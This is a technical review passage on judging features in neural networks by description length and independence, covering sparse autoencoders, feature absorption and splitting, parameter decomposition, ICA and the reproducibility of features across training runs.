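A real compressor can only overestimate Kolmogorov complexity, apart from a constant for the length of the decompressor. But mutual information is a difference between complexities, so an estimate of it can be too high or too low. If the first 100,000 binary digits of π are written out twice, the common compression program gzip finds no pattern in the first copy but encodes the second as a repeat, so the copies seem to share nearly 100,000 bits. The true figure is tiny, because a short program prints both. For two identical random files of a million bits each, gzip's estimate is too low. It searches for repeats only within the previous 32 kilobytes, and each file is 125 kilobytes long, so the files seem to share nothing. A better compressor would avoid both errors, but no practical compressor will find what a text has in common with a securely encrypted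 copy of it.

Limits on computing time also undermine the proofs. All of the results above use the rule that describing $x$ and then $y$ takes as many bits as describing $y$ and then $x$. Suppose $x$ is a pair of random 1,000-bit primes and $y$ is their product. Describing the primes first takes about 2,000 bits, and a fast program then computes the product. Describing the product first also takes about 2,000 bits. The product determines the primes, but no known program for an ordinary computer can find them in a reasonable time. We would have to add roughly 500 bits, because factoring the product is fast once we know about half the bits of one prime. The order therefore matters when time is limited, so we can't prove an agreement theorem for practical compressors just by substituting compressed lengths into the existing proof.

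The additive constants would be a problem even if we could compute Kolmogorov complexity. They become negligible as strings get longer, but for particular strings there is no definite answer to whether $I(x:y)$ is "approximately zero". Janzing and Schölkopf leave the threshold open and compare it to the cutoff in a test of statistical dependence. If translating between Ann's and Ben's computers takes 1,000 bits, the theorem for strings is not useful for a 100-bit summary, since a 1,000-bit program could contain the whole summary.

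More data hardly helps to tell cause from effect. The 10-bit difference at 1,000 observations grows to only about 20 bits at a million, so a change of programming language that shifts the comparison by 1,000 bits could still reverse the answer. Scores such as CISC avoid this by fixing the family of models and the code in advance, but two researchers who fix them differently can infer opposite directions from the same data.

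## What do description-length criteria say about features in neural networks?

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, called activations, and changes the list at every layer. In GPT-2 small, an early model from OpenAI, the list has 768 numbers. Researchers who study the insides of these models treat the activations as observables and look for latents that explain them. They call such a latent a feature if it seems to stand for something, such as "this text is French". Individual activations rarely work as features because each tends to respond to many unrelated things.

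### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

A common hypothesis is that a network represents each concept as a direction in activation space, and that when several concepts apply, the activations are the sum of their directions. A 768-dimensional space can hold only 768 mutually perpendicular directions, but it can hold far more that are nearly perpendicular. The cosine similarity of two random directions in that space typically has a magnitude of about 0.04, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical. As long as few concepts apply at once, a network can therefore represent more concepts than it has dimensions, which is called superposition.

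A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to recover those directions. It first turns the activations $h$ into a longer list $z$ of numbers that are zero or positive, then uses $z$ to reconstruct $h$:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of $z$ is a feature, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is its direction. The columns together form the dictionary. *Latent Terms* (2026) gives the usual loss function that training minimizes:

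$$\mathcal{L} = \|h-\hat h\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1.$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the entries of $z$, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$, and it pushes most entries to zero. Designers usually fix the length of the directions, since otherwise training could lower the second term by shrinking $z$ and lengthening the directions to compensate. The average number of nonzero entries is called $L_0$.

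### How sparsity stands in for code length

This loss resembles the length of an explicit code in which a sender transmits $z$, then $h$ given $z$. If the reconstruction errors are normally distributed, encoding them takes a constant number of bits plus a multiple of the squared error. If each entry of $z$ is exponentially distributed, encoding it takes a constant number of bits plus a multiple of its value, which gives the second term. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) likewise treats the sparsity penalty as the amount of information sent and the reconstruction error as the distortion.

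The loss omits the constants. This is harmless when we compare dictionaries of the same size, but a wider dictionary has more entries to encode, and the loss doesn't include the extra description length.

Suppose the activations lie evenly around a circle of radius 1. Four features, pointing up, down, left and right, reconstruct every point exactly, and the entries of $z$ add up to 1.27 on average. With 1,000 features in random directions, almost every point lies in the direction of some feature, so the sum falls to about 1. The larger dictionary therefore has a lower loss, even though specifying which feature is active takes about 10 bits and the points don't fall into 1,000 distinct kinds. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a random dictionary of 1,000 features has a lower loss than the best dictionary of two.

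### Choosing a dictionary by its code length

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, proposed to compare SAEs by code length instead of sparsity. They call an SAE chosen this way an MDL-SAE. Among dictionaries that reconstruct the activations equally well, it is the one that lets a sender transmit $z$ in the fewest bits. If $L_0$ features out of $D$ are active and each value takes $B$ bits, the length is at most about

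$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D).$$

The $\log_2 D$ is the price of saying which feature is active, so doubling the dictionary adds one bit per active feature.

Their example is an SAE for GPT-2 with 25,000 features, of which 65 are active at a time. At 7 bits per value, the SAE's description takes 1,405 bits per token, compared with 5,376 for sending the 768 activations directly. This comparison somewhat favors the SAE, because its reconstruction captures only 93% of the variance. By the same formula, doubling the dictionary would shorten the description only if it reduced the number of active features by at least three.

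At the other extreme, a dictionary could have a separate entry for every possible text of 128 tokens. Only one feature would ever be active, which is as sparse as possible, but the formula gives about 2,006 bits per token. (The paper prints 13,993, apparently because it multiplied two terms that its formula adds.)

None of these figures includes the dictionary. Ayonrinde and colleagues argue that its length becomes negligible with enough data, because it doesn't grow with the dataset. This is right for the GPT-2 SAE, whose dictionary takes 154 million bits at 8 bits per number. The savings exceed this after about 39,000 tokens. But the argument fails for a dictionary that grows with the data. Given a billion tokens, a sender could list every set of activations and then identify each with a 30-bit index, far fewer than 1,405 bits. This is a bad description only because the list takes about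 6,000 bits per token.

*A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality* (Elmoznino, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2024) measures the full length of a code that describes a set of activations by "sentences" in a made-up language. This length includes the language, the sentences, the function that turns sentences into activations, and the corrections for the function's errors. The paper calls a representation compositional if the total is large compared with the combined length of the function and the corrections. If every sentence needs its own arbitrary meaning, as idioms do, the function is long and the representation is less compositional.

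Ayonrinde and colleagues tested their criterion on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digit images. They trained SAEs of different widths to the same mean squared error, 0.015, and rounded the feature values to about 5 bits. With narrow dictionaries, many features were active, and their values took up most of the message. These features were small fragments or diffuse patterns. With very wide dictionaries, few features were active, but identifying each one took many bits, and the features looked like whole digits from the dataset. Dictionaries of intermediate width gave the shortest code, and their features were pen strokes that several digits share. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one experiment on simple images, and the researchers themselves judged that strokes are the meaningful parts.

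### Features that people can understand separately

A short code can be unreadable, as the scrambled labels showed. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore also require independent additivity, which means that the explanation of several active features together must be roughly the sum of their separate explanations. With 25,000 features there are more than 300 million pairs, so nobody could learn how each pair interacts. An SAE's decoder meets the requirement because it adds the features' directions.

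They infer that the code length of $z$ is the sum of the features' separate code lengths. This doesn't quite follow, because we can understand "French" and "legal" separately even if French texts are more often legal than others, and a sender could use that correlation to shorten the message. Coding correlated features separately makes the message longer, on average, by exactly their total correlation. A criterion that assumes separate codes therefore favors features that are independent of one another, as well as features people can understand one at a time.

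In feature splitting, a wider dictionary replaces one broad feature with several narrower ones. Suppose 10% of texts are French and 10% are legal. An SAE could have one feature for each property, or three features that never occur together, for French legal texts, other French texts and other legal texts. The three-feature version is always sparser, because a French legal text activates one feature instead of two.

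| | Two features, in bits | Three features, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of texts are both French and legal (independent) | 0.938 | 0.954 |
| 5% of texts are both | 0.938 | 0.859 |

So minimizing code length avoids the split when the properties are independent, but favors it when they are strongly correlated. Ayonrinde and colleagues regard this as a reasonable rule for when a combination should get its own feature, similar to Yudkowsky's rule for coining words. But splitting also removes the two general features, so anyone who wants to detect French has to know about both parts.

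### When "animal" stops firing for dogs

The problem is worse when one concept contains another. Suppose "animal" applies to 20% of tokens and "dog" to 5%, and every dog is an animal. An SAE can learn these two features, or it can replace "animal" with "animal but not dog" and make the "dog" feature point along the sum of the two concepts' directions. Both versions reconstruct the activations perfectly.

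| Features | How the sender encodes them | Bits per token | Average number active |
|---|---|---|---|
| "animal" and "dog" | Each separately | 1.008 | 0.25 |
| "animal but not dog" and "dog" | Each separately | 0.896 | 0.20 |
| "animal" and "dog" | "dog" only when "animal" is on | 0.884 | 0.25 |
| "animal but not dog" and "dog" | One choice among neither, the first and the second | 0.884 | 0.20 |

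If the sender encodes the features separately, the second version has a shorter code because its features are nearly independent. They share 0.012 bits of information, compared with 0.124 bits for "animal" and "dog". Minimizing code length therefore doesn't prevent this distortion when features are encoded separately. The distortion shortens the code whenever the general feature is on at most half the time, which is true of most features in a sparse dictionary.

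A code that sends "dog" only when "animal" is on reaches the joint entropy, 0.884 bits, and keeps both concepts. Ayonrinde and colleagues recommend dictionaries with this tree structure, using animals and birds as their example. The sender has to specify which feature is the parent, but picking one out of 25,000 takes only 15 bits. The tree saves that many bits, relative to the second row of the table, after about 1,200 tokens.

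The code in the last row, designed for groups of mutually exclusive features, takes 0.884 bits, the same as the tree code, but it favors "animal but not dog". Because the two lengths are equal, the choice of code, rather than the data, determines whether the dictionary has a feature for "animal".

### Absorption in real dictionaries

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) named this distortion "feature absorption" and showed that ordinary SAEs produce it. Its experiment used artificial activations built from four perpendicular directions, the first active 25% of the time and the others 5%. The SAE recovered all four directions when they were active independently. But when the second direction was active only if the first was, the SAE's first feature stopped firing wherever its second did, and the second feature's direction became the sum of the first two directions.

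The loss is lower when a single feature represents both "animal" and "dog" on dog tokens. If every feature's direction has length 1, a dog token needs a value of 1 for "animal" and 1 for "dog", a total of 2. A single feature pointing in the combined direction needs a value of only $\sqrt2$, or about 1.41.

They then looked at Gemma Scope, a set of SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on its language model Gemma 2. One feature appeared to detect tokens that start with S fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.81. But it didn't fire on "short". A feature for the word "short" fired instead, and its direction had a small component along "starts with S". When they removed this feature, the model's ability to identify the first letter of "short" fell sharply. If they first took out the "starts with S" component, removing the rest had little effect. So for this word, the narrow feature supplied the first-letter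 information in place of the general one.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in wider and sparser dictionaries. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports average rates as high as about 0.35. They think their measure is probably an underestimate, because it counts only cases where the general feature doesn't activate at all and one other feature clearly replaces it. Absorption matters for safety because someone who monitors a feature for deception could miss the cases that a narrower feature has absorbed.

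Making the dictionary narrower causes a different problem. An SAE with too few features merges correlated concepts into one, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* calls hedging.

Other researchers have changed the structure of the dictionary. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) notes that nested dictionaries, known as Matryoshka SAEs, reduced absorption in artificial data. In a nested dictionary, the first few features are trained to reconstruct the activations without the rest, so an "animal" feature among them that ignored dogs would leave large errors.

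A tree needs a way to identify parents. Cao (2026), in *Tree SAE*, found that requiring only that the parent fire whenever the child does often links unrelated concepts. For example, if 95% of a dataset is in English and "dog" fires only on English text, "English" qualifies as a parent of "dog". A tree code would also accept "English" if there were no better candidate, because it saves 0.004 bits per token. Cao's method therefore also requires the parent to help reconstruct the activations that the child represents.

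*HiPACE* (2026) examines the opposite outcome, which it also calls absorption, where a shared feature such as "fruit" replaces separate ones for apples, bananas and pears. Suppose $k$ children are active, and each differs from the shared direction by an amount $\alpha$. Using one shared feature incurs the sparsity penalty once but loses the differences, for a cost of $\lambda + \alpha^2k$. Using separate features costs $\lambda k$. The shared feature wins when

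$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1},$$

which is the boundary *HiPACE* gives. In SAEs for Pythia-160m, a small language model, families of related words followed the order that the formula predicts. So the same pair of concepts can lose its general feature or its specific ones, depending on how the loss weighs sparsity against error.

### Who does the interpreting?

*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, including Ayonrinde, 2026) attempts a more general definition of a good explanation. It splits the length of an explanation into two parts. The representation cost is the number of bits needed to describe the network's parts and how they connect. The interpretation cost is the number of bits needed to relate those parts to concepts that people already have. Rewriting a network in a shorter form improves the explanation only if it lowers the representation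 cost by more than it raises the interpretation cost.

The representation cost is much easier to calculate than the interpretation cost, so most methods minimize only the representation cost. Gauderis and colleagues prove that this is safe if the code ranks representations in the same order as the interpretation cost does. Researchers could try to choose such a code by giving shorter codewords to sparse or hierarchical structures. But the theorem assumes that the code matches human understanding, and most of what we would like to know is which codes do. Under some codes, "animal" and "animal but not dog" can have equal representation costs, and we prefer "animal" because it is a concept we already use.

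### Describing the parameters instead

SAEs describe what a network represents, but not how its weights compute it. Parameter decomposition methods try to split the weights into parts so that the network needs only a few of them for any given input. Two such methods appeared in 2025. Attribution-based parameter decomposition used gradients to estimate which parts mattered, but each part was as large as the whole network, so the method was impractical for big models. Stochastic parameter decomposition used much smaller parts and tested them by switching some off at random.

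Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended the second method to a whole language model, though a small one, with four layers and 67 million parameters. Their method, VPD, works as follows:

1. Write each weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices called subcomponents, plus a small remainder. Each subcomponent measures how strongly its input points in one direction, then writes a proportional amount in another direction.
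2. Train a second network to predict how important each subcomponent is for each token, from 0 to 1.
3. Multiply each subcomponent by a number between its importance and 1. An unimportant one can therefore be on, off or anywhere between, while a fully important one stays on. The output must stay close to the original.
4. Choose some of these numbers at random and others by searching for the combination that does the most damage. Penalize the total importance, so that few subcomponents count as necessary.

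The third step is meant to prevent splitting. Suppose a network uses a single weight of 3 on both French and English text. A false decomposition could split it into a weight of 3 for French, another 3 for English, and a −3 that counts as unimportant everywhere, so that they still add up to 3. On French text, the French weight alone gives the right answer. The English weight is supposedly unimportant there, so switching it back on shouldn't change the answer, but it raises the total from 3 to 6.

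A description-length argument adds a further penalty. A subcomponent that the network uses often needs more precise numbers, because any rounding error affects more tokens. If the damage from a rounding error grows with the square of the error, a subcomponent that matters for $m$ tokens needs about $\tfrac12\log_2 m$ bits per number, plus a constant. The two-part code uses the same number of bits for a parameter estimated from $m$ observations. The penalty slightly favors two subcomponents that each matter a quarter of the time over one that matters half the time, so it helps to separate unrelated jobs.

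The decomposition used about 10,000 subcomponents, and an average of 205 mattered for each token. The table shows the network's prediction loss when different sets of subcomponents are on. The last column shows the share of the original training that would produce an equally good model.

| Subcomponents | Loss | Equivalent training |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 2.71 | 100% |
| All on | 2.72 | 82% |
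| Unimportant ones partly off, at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

Many of the subcomponents have recognizable roles. One responds to words such as "and", "or" and "but", and another to forms of "to be". Bushnaq and colleagues also compared VPD with transcoders, relatives of SAEs that predict a layer's output from its input. When they gave transcoders larger dictionaries, the number of features in use grew almost in proportion. When they increased VPD's capacity from half to four times the original, the number of subcomponents in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000. This is good evidence that VPD resists splitting, at least in a small model. VPD also reconstructed the network better at a given level of sparsity, but that advantage disappeared when the researchers trained both methods on the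 same objectives.

The decomposition was less resistant to deliberate damage. After 20 steps of searching for harmful combinations, the divergence from the original output was 0.83, and after 320 steps it was 40. Subcomponents that are supposedly unimportant can thus change the output drastically in combination. Bushnaq and colleagues want to improve this, but they don't think a decomposition should survive every attack. In superposition, inactive parts add small errors that usually cancel, but an attacker can keep only the ones that push the output in the same direction.

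### What should the short description describe?

Bushnaq and colleagues point out that methods that look for short descriptions can describe different things. An SAE gives a short description of a network's activations, while VPD gives a short description of the parameters that matter for an input. Bushnaq and colleagues want a short description of the computation, meaning the steps that turn the input into the output.

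Something with a short description can still involve long or complicated computation. Whether a large number is prime takes only one bit to record, but working it out may take many steps. A program that computes the digits of π has few parameters and can run forever. In a neural network, two subcomponents that are simple on their own may interact in a complicated way when their outputs pass through a nonlinear function such as ReLU.

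Bushnaq and colleagues therefore regard their penalties as proxies, and say that nobody yet has a principled measure of how simple a subcomponent's computation is. Their diagrams show how strongly the subcomponents influence one another on particular texts, but nobody could calculate the network's output from a diagram alone, so the diagrams don't yet explain the computation.

Parameter decomposition relies less on the researcher's choice of code than SAEs do, because every combination of subcomponents is a possible setting of the original network's weights, whereas an SAE can add a feature that the network has no mechanism for. VPD still assumes that the basic parts are simple matrices and that the network uses only a few of them at a time.

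### Do networks learn the features with the shortest code?

The codes discussed so far are ones that researchers use to examine a trained network. A separate question is whether training favors features that give short descriptions of the data. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* by predicting when a network would switch from one feature to another.

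The prediction comes from the two-part code, in which a complex rule gives a shorter total only once there are enough examples to offset its extra length. Suppose a rule based on color takes 100 bits to describe and adds 0.30 bits per label, while a rule based on shape takes 1,000 bits and adds 0.05 per label. The shape rule gives the shorter total once there are more than 900/0.25 = 3,600 examples.

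They altered MNIST so that each image had three clues to whether the digit was large or small. The digit's shape was the real cause of the label, and its color was an easy but unreliable clue. The third clue, a small watermark from a bank of random patterns, was highly predictive but had to be memorized. They trained networks on datasets of different sizes and measured how much accuracy fell when they shuffled each clue across images.

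With little data, networks relied on color, and with more data they switched to shape. In a second set of experiments, they relied on shape first and then switched to watermarks. A larger bank of watermarks delayed this switch, as the theory predicts, because a larger bank takes longer to describe. Across all settings, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

More training data can therefore make a network less reliable. If the watermarks change once the network is in use, one that was trained on fewer examples and still relied on shape would do better.

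This is strong evidence for the theory on an artificial task, but the length of a rule here depends on the network. Marty and colleagues measured it by prequential coding, using networks trained on data in which only one clue was informative. They counted the extra bits the network uses on its predictions before it has learned the rule. By this measure, a feature is simple if that kind of network learns it quickly. A different architecture could rank the same features differently, and prior training can make an otherwise complex feature quick to learn.

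The theory also compares rules that each use a single clue, so it predicts abrupt switches from one clue to the other. But real networks used both clues near the switching point and shifted gradually.

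## What do independence criteria say about features in neural networks?

To apply the conditional-independence criterion to a neural network, we have to choose the observables, which could be the tokens or the activations. We might also want the features to be independent of one another. A feature can pass one of these tests and fail another.

Suppose a language model reads the three tokens of the topic example. It has one feature for the topic and another for the word choice, which is 0 for "cat" or "hammer" and 1 for "dog" or "saw". Both features have a value at every token. The table shows how many bits of dependence are left.

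| What should be independent | Topic | Word choice |
|---|---|---|
| The three tokens, once we know the feature's values | 0 | 2 |
| The feature's values at the three positions | 2 | 0 |

The topic stays the same from one position to the next, so it explains all the dependence between tokens but fails the test across positions.

If we use the activations as observables, the test is too easy. Any dictionary that reconstructs the activations exactly will pass, for the same reason that Suppes and Zanotti's copy of the data does.

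Researchers can also intervene on a feature by steering, or pushing the activations along the feature's direction. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) distinguishes two tests of this kind. Two features are disjoint if we can predict the effect of steering with both from the effects of steering with each alone. They are independent if steering with one concept doesn't change how the model uses the others. Statistical independence guarantees neither, because a later layer can combine two features that are unrelated in the data.

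### Five hidden processes

We can also reverse the criterion and ask whether several latents are independent of one another given the observables. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues studied this in *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026), using small transformers trained on sequences from five hidden processes running side by side. Three of the processes have three hidden states each and emit one of three symbols at every step, while the other two emit one of four. Each combination of five symbols becomes a single token, so there are $3^3 \times 4^2 = 432$ tokens, and nothing about a token reveals that it has parts.

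To predict the next token well, a model needs to know what the tokens so far imply about the hidden states. A **joint representation** records a probability for every combination of states. With three states per process there are $3^5 = 243$ combinations, and because the probabilities add up to 1, they vary in 242 dimensions. A **factored representation** tracks each process separately, using two dimensions for each, or 10 in total. (Two of the processes have no finite set of hidden states, but three numbers, one of them fixed, summarize what their past reveals about their future, so the count is the same.)

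The factored version loses nothing if the processes' states are independent given the tokens so far. States that start out independent can become dependent once we observe the tokens. For example, if $A$ and $B$ are independent fair coin flips and we observe only $A \text{ xor } B$, then each flip determines the other.

Shai and colleagues counted how many dimensions captured 95% of the variance in the activations. By this measure, the ideal factored representation needs 10 dimensions and the ideal joint one needs 135. The main model's activations had 120 dimensions, and it used about 100 of them before training and 11 afterwards. This model was too small to hold the full joint representation, but models with 480 dimensions, which could hold it, also learned a factored one.

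They then varied one process at a time while holding the others fixed. The five processes used 14 dimensions in total when measured separately and 12 when their data were pooled, so they shared few directions. Shai and colleagues also measured the overlap between subspaces, from 0 for perpendicular to 1 for one contained in the other, because subspaces can span separate dimensions without being perpendicular. The overlap fell markedly during training for all ten pairs of processes, but only in the two main directions for each process, which are the two the theory predicts.

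In another experiment, the processes formed a chain in which each one's behavior depended on symbols emitted earlier in the chain. The tokens reveal those symbols, so the hidden states are still independent given the tokens, and the activations again settled at about 10 dimensions.

### When factoring loses information

Shai and colleagues broke the conditional independence by replacing some of the tokens at random. A smaller example shows why this works. Suppose each token displays two hidden fair bits 80% of the time, and is otherwise drawn at random from the four possibilities. If the token displays 1 and 1, both bits are 1 with probability 0.85, and each other combination has probability 0.05. Each bit is therefore 1 with probability 0.9. But if we learn that one bit is 0, the token must have been random, so the other bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Given the token, the bits have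 a total correlation of 0.090 bits, which a factored representation omits. Omitting it adds at most 0.090 bits, on average, to the length of a code for all the tokens that follow.

The model therefore has to trade a compact representation against an accurate one. In the experiments, the share of random tokens ranged from 0.1% to 50%. At every noise level, the activations collapsed to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. They stayed there when there was little noise, but with more noise they later spread into more dimensions and the predictions improved.

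Shai and colleagues conclude that transformers have a bias toward factoring, even when it makes predictions worse. Part of the effect may simply come from the order in which the networks learn. Each process's own state probably improves predictions much more than the correlations between processes do, so we would expect a network to learn that state first. Simple recurrent networks also factored, though less sharply, with 10 dimensions in a network of width 32 and about 16 in one of width 64.

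These are small models trained on artificial data, and the researchers knew the factors in advance. Each factor also occupies a two-dimensional region instead of a single direction, so it isn't a feature in the usual sense. An SAE would have to divide that region among several directions, and there may be many equally good ways to divide it.

### What an SAE's loss assumes

Coding an SAE's features separately wastes bits equal to their total correlation, which is very hard to measure. Forty yes-or-no features have about a trillion joint states, far more than any sample could cover. *Rectified LpJEPA* (2026), which trains networks to produce sparse representations, calls estimating total correlation intractable in high dimensions. It measures dependence between pairs of features with a statistic called HSIC, and finds less dependence among its own features than among those of several earlier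 methods. But pairwise tests can miss dependence among three or more features. For example, two fair coin flips and their XOR are pairwise independent, even though any two of them determine the third.

There is better evidence about dependence across positions. The SAE's sparsity penalty is a sum with one term per token. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) point out that if we read this penalty as a negative log prior, the prior treats features at different positions as independent. Real activations are strongly dependent across positions. In two language models, the activations at the 500 preceding tokens accounted for up to 80% of the variance in the current token's activation. Lubana and colleagues propose splitting each activation into a part predictable from context and a remainder, and assuming independence across positions only for the remainder.

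*The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou et al., 2026) makes the same argument about images, which vision models divide into patches. Shuffling the patches along with their features doesn't change the SAE's loss, so the loss gives no advantage to one feature that covers a whole staircase over several features that each cover scattered pieces of it. However, the loss doesn't force SAEs to fragment concepts this way.

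Their alternative splits each feature's activity into a smooth part, which should agree between neighboring patches, and a local part for edges and small objects. It recovered the true concepts better in 288 of 300 artificial settings, partly because the artificial data had the spatial structure the method assumes. The results on DINOv2, a vision model from Meta, are more informative. The method found more coherent features there too, though it reconstructed fine detail less accurately.

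### Independent component analysis as a rival

ICA optimizes for independent features directly, by finding directions along which the distribution of activations is as far from normal as possible. This also favors rare features. Excess kurtosis, a common measure of heavy tails, is 0 for a normal distribution and 95 for an on-or-off variable that is on 1% of the time.

Liu and Han (2026), in *ICA Lens*, argue that researchers gave up on ICA too early because the standard algorithm often fails on language models. On a million raw activations per layer from GPT-2 small, the algorithm converged in only 2 of 12 layers. It converged in 10 after they rescaled every activation to the same length and accepted a fit once 95% of the components had settled.

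Liu and Han sampled 150 components at random from three language models, and annotators labeled 127 of them with high confidence. One component responded strongly to "after" in "I went outside to play after I finished my homework" and only weakly to "when" in the same place. They also tested how well a few features could predict a text's category. ICA did about as well as public SAEs on this test, and better at removing one category's information while leaving the others intact, as long as they removed only a small or moderate number of features.

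ICA and SAEs find partly different directions. In the sample from each model, the median ICA component had a cosine similarity of only about 0.43 with the nearest SAE feature. ICA also can't find more components than there are dimensions, so it can't separate all the concepts in superposition. Having more concepts than dimensions also violates an assumption of the proof that ICA recovers the true components. ICA's success is therefore good evidence that unusual directions tend to be interpretable, but weaker evidence that the underlying concepts are independent.

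### The condensation score on real features

None of these methods checks whether the features explain the dependence between tokens. Jan Kirchner tested this in April 2026 using the condensation score, which counts the bits someone has to read to answer questions about the observables. His procedure was:

1. Run 50,000 short windows of text through a model and record the activations at the last token.
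2. Extract features with an SAE, with principal component analysis (PCA, which finds the directions of greatest variance) or, as a control, with random directions.
3. Turn each feature into a yes-or-no variable by choosing a threshold.
4. File the most informative features under the token positions with which they share information. File every token under its own position too, so that no information is missing.
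5. Compare the score with that of the tokens filed separately.

He tried a range of thresholds and reported the best result for each method.

Different rules for choosing scopes can give different results. Kirchner trained a four-layer transformer on the topic example and could read the topic perfectly from its activations. The topic shares information with all three tokens, so his rule gives the correct scope, {1, 2, 3}. Another common approach is to delete a feature and see which predictions get worse. That gives {2, 3}, because the model has no information about the topic before it reads the first token. This scope is the misfiled version from the earlier comparison, which scores worse. The deletion test shows which predictions the model uses a feature for, and these may differ from the tokens the feature is about.

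His first full test used artificial sequences of eight tokens with seven planted concepts, each present 15% of the time. One concept concerned all eight tokens, two concerned four tokens each, and four concerned adjacent pairs. The SAE closed 86% of the gap between separate filing and the ideal score, and its best threshold matched the true rate of 15%. PCA and random directions did much worse.

The order was the same on the opening words of children's stories from the TinyStories dataset, with smaller gaps. The SAE's top feature detected "once upon a time there was a", which is informative about all eight positions. PCA's top feature detected whether the last word was a function word.

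PCA did best on a third task, induction. GPT-2 small read five random words followed by a repeat of the first, and had to predict the second. It was right 75% of the time. Positions 1 and 6 share one concept, the identity of the repeated word, which is one of 50 and so carries $\log_2 50 = 5.64$ bits. Each method could use only four features. Each SAE feature was on for a single word, so four of them carry 0.56 bits, while four PCA features, each on for about 20% of the words, carry up to 2.89 bits.

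Kirchner sees the SAE's result as feature splitting, since one concept becomes fifty features. But condensation counts latents that share a scope as one latent, so all fifty features together would carry the full 5.64 bits. The SAE's loss therefore depends on the limit of four features.

No method beat separate filing by more than about 0.1 bits on three other tasks. These used random 12-word windows of web text, where positions have nothing consistent in common, templates filled with unrelated words, and additions that GPT-2 can't do. The web result probably reflects the choice of positions as observables, and phrases or clauses might share more.

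The experiments have other limits. Yes-or-no thresholds discard much of the information in a feature, and the size of the differences depends on how the questions are weighted. Most importantly, Kirchner didn't test Eisenstat's theorem that good filings must agree. He suggested testing it by training two SAEs from different random seeds and comparing their best-scoring concepts.

### Do two training runs find the same features?

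In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) also compared SAEs from different seeds, but without using the condensation score. They paired each feature in one SAE with a feature in another to maximize the total similarity between paired directions. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner whether they compared the directions it reads from or those it writes to, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for both. Two SAEs for the small model Pythia-160m shared 42% of their features, and two larger ones for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. The shared fraction fell as SAEs got larger. Many unshared features were still easy to interpret, so a single run misses features that people would recognize.

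In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and found more agreement. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Their test for a match was easier to pass, because it compared only the directions that features write to and let several features share a match. Agreement also depended on the type of SAE. In the table, TopK keeps a fixed number of the largest feature values, hierarchical TopK trains for several such numbers at once, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature.

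| Type of SAE | Average number active | Variance explained | Features found in at least 95% of runs | Features found in at most 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with sparsity penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| Hierarchical TopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

At similar sparsity, the types that reconstruct the activations better have less reproducible features. Longer training improved reproducibility only up to a point, and about 8% of TopK features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

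The unstable features matter less than their number suggests. Removing them did less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions than removing a quarter as many stable features. They often responded to spelling, such as a fragment of a word. Gerasimov and colleagues think many arise because SAEs divide the same region of activation space in different ways, much as factor analysts can rotate their factors. They tested this on artificial data with 80 features in general positions and 20 confined to a single plane. The 80 reappeared in almost every run, while the 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of runs.

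In GPT-2, the region spanned by one run's unstable features also described other runs' unstable features well. But the region's effective dimension was about 60% that of the whole activation space, so we would expect considerable overlap by chance.

Features with similar directions can behave differently. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) removed a feature from a vision model and, separately, its match from another sparse autoencoder (SAE) run, then compared the changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size. None passed when Li shuffled the matches or used an SAE with random directions.

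This is a stricter standard than a cosine similarity of 0.7. Let $c$ be the cosine similarity of the two directions, $\rho$ the similarity of the features' patterns of activity and $r$ the ratio of their strengths. At the layer where Li removes them, the squared difference relative to the squared size of the first change is

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho.$$

If the two features are always active together and with equal strength, $\rho$ and $r$ are both 1, and a similarity of 0.7 gives an error of 0.6. Li's limit is 0.25, which would require a similarity of at least 0.875. The test uses the model's final output, but applying the same limit at this layer correctly predicted the test's outcome for at least 98.7% of pairs in the first set of test images.

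### Reproducible features can still be wrong

Even if every run learned exactly the same features, the runs could all have replaced "animal" with "animal but not dog", since this kind of absorption lowers the loss whatever the seed. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of identifiability. A representation is **statistically identifiable** if every optimal training run produces the same one, up to a simple transformation such as a rotation. It is **structurally identifiable** if it also matches the latents that generated the data, which comparing seeds does not test.

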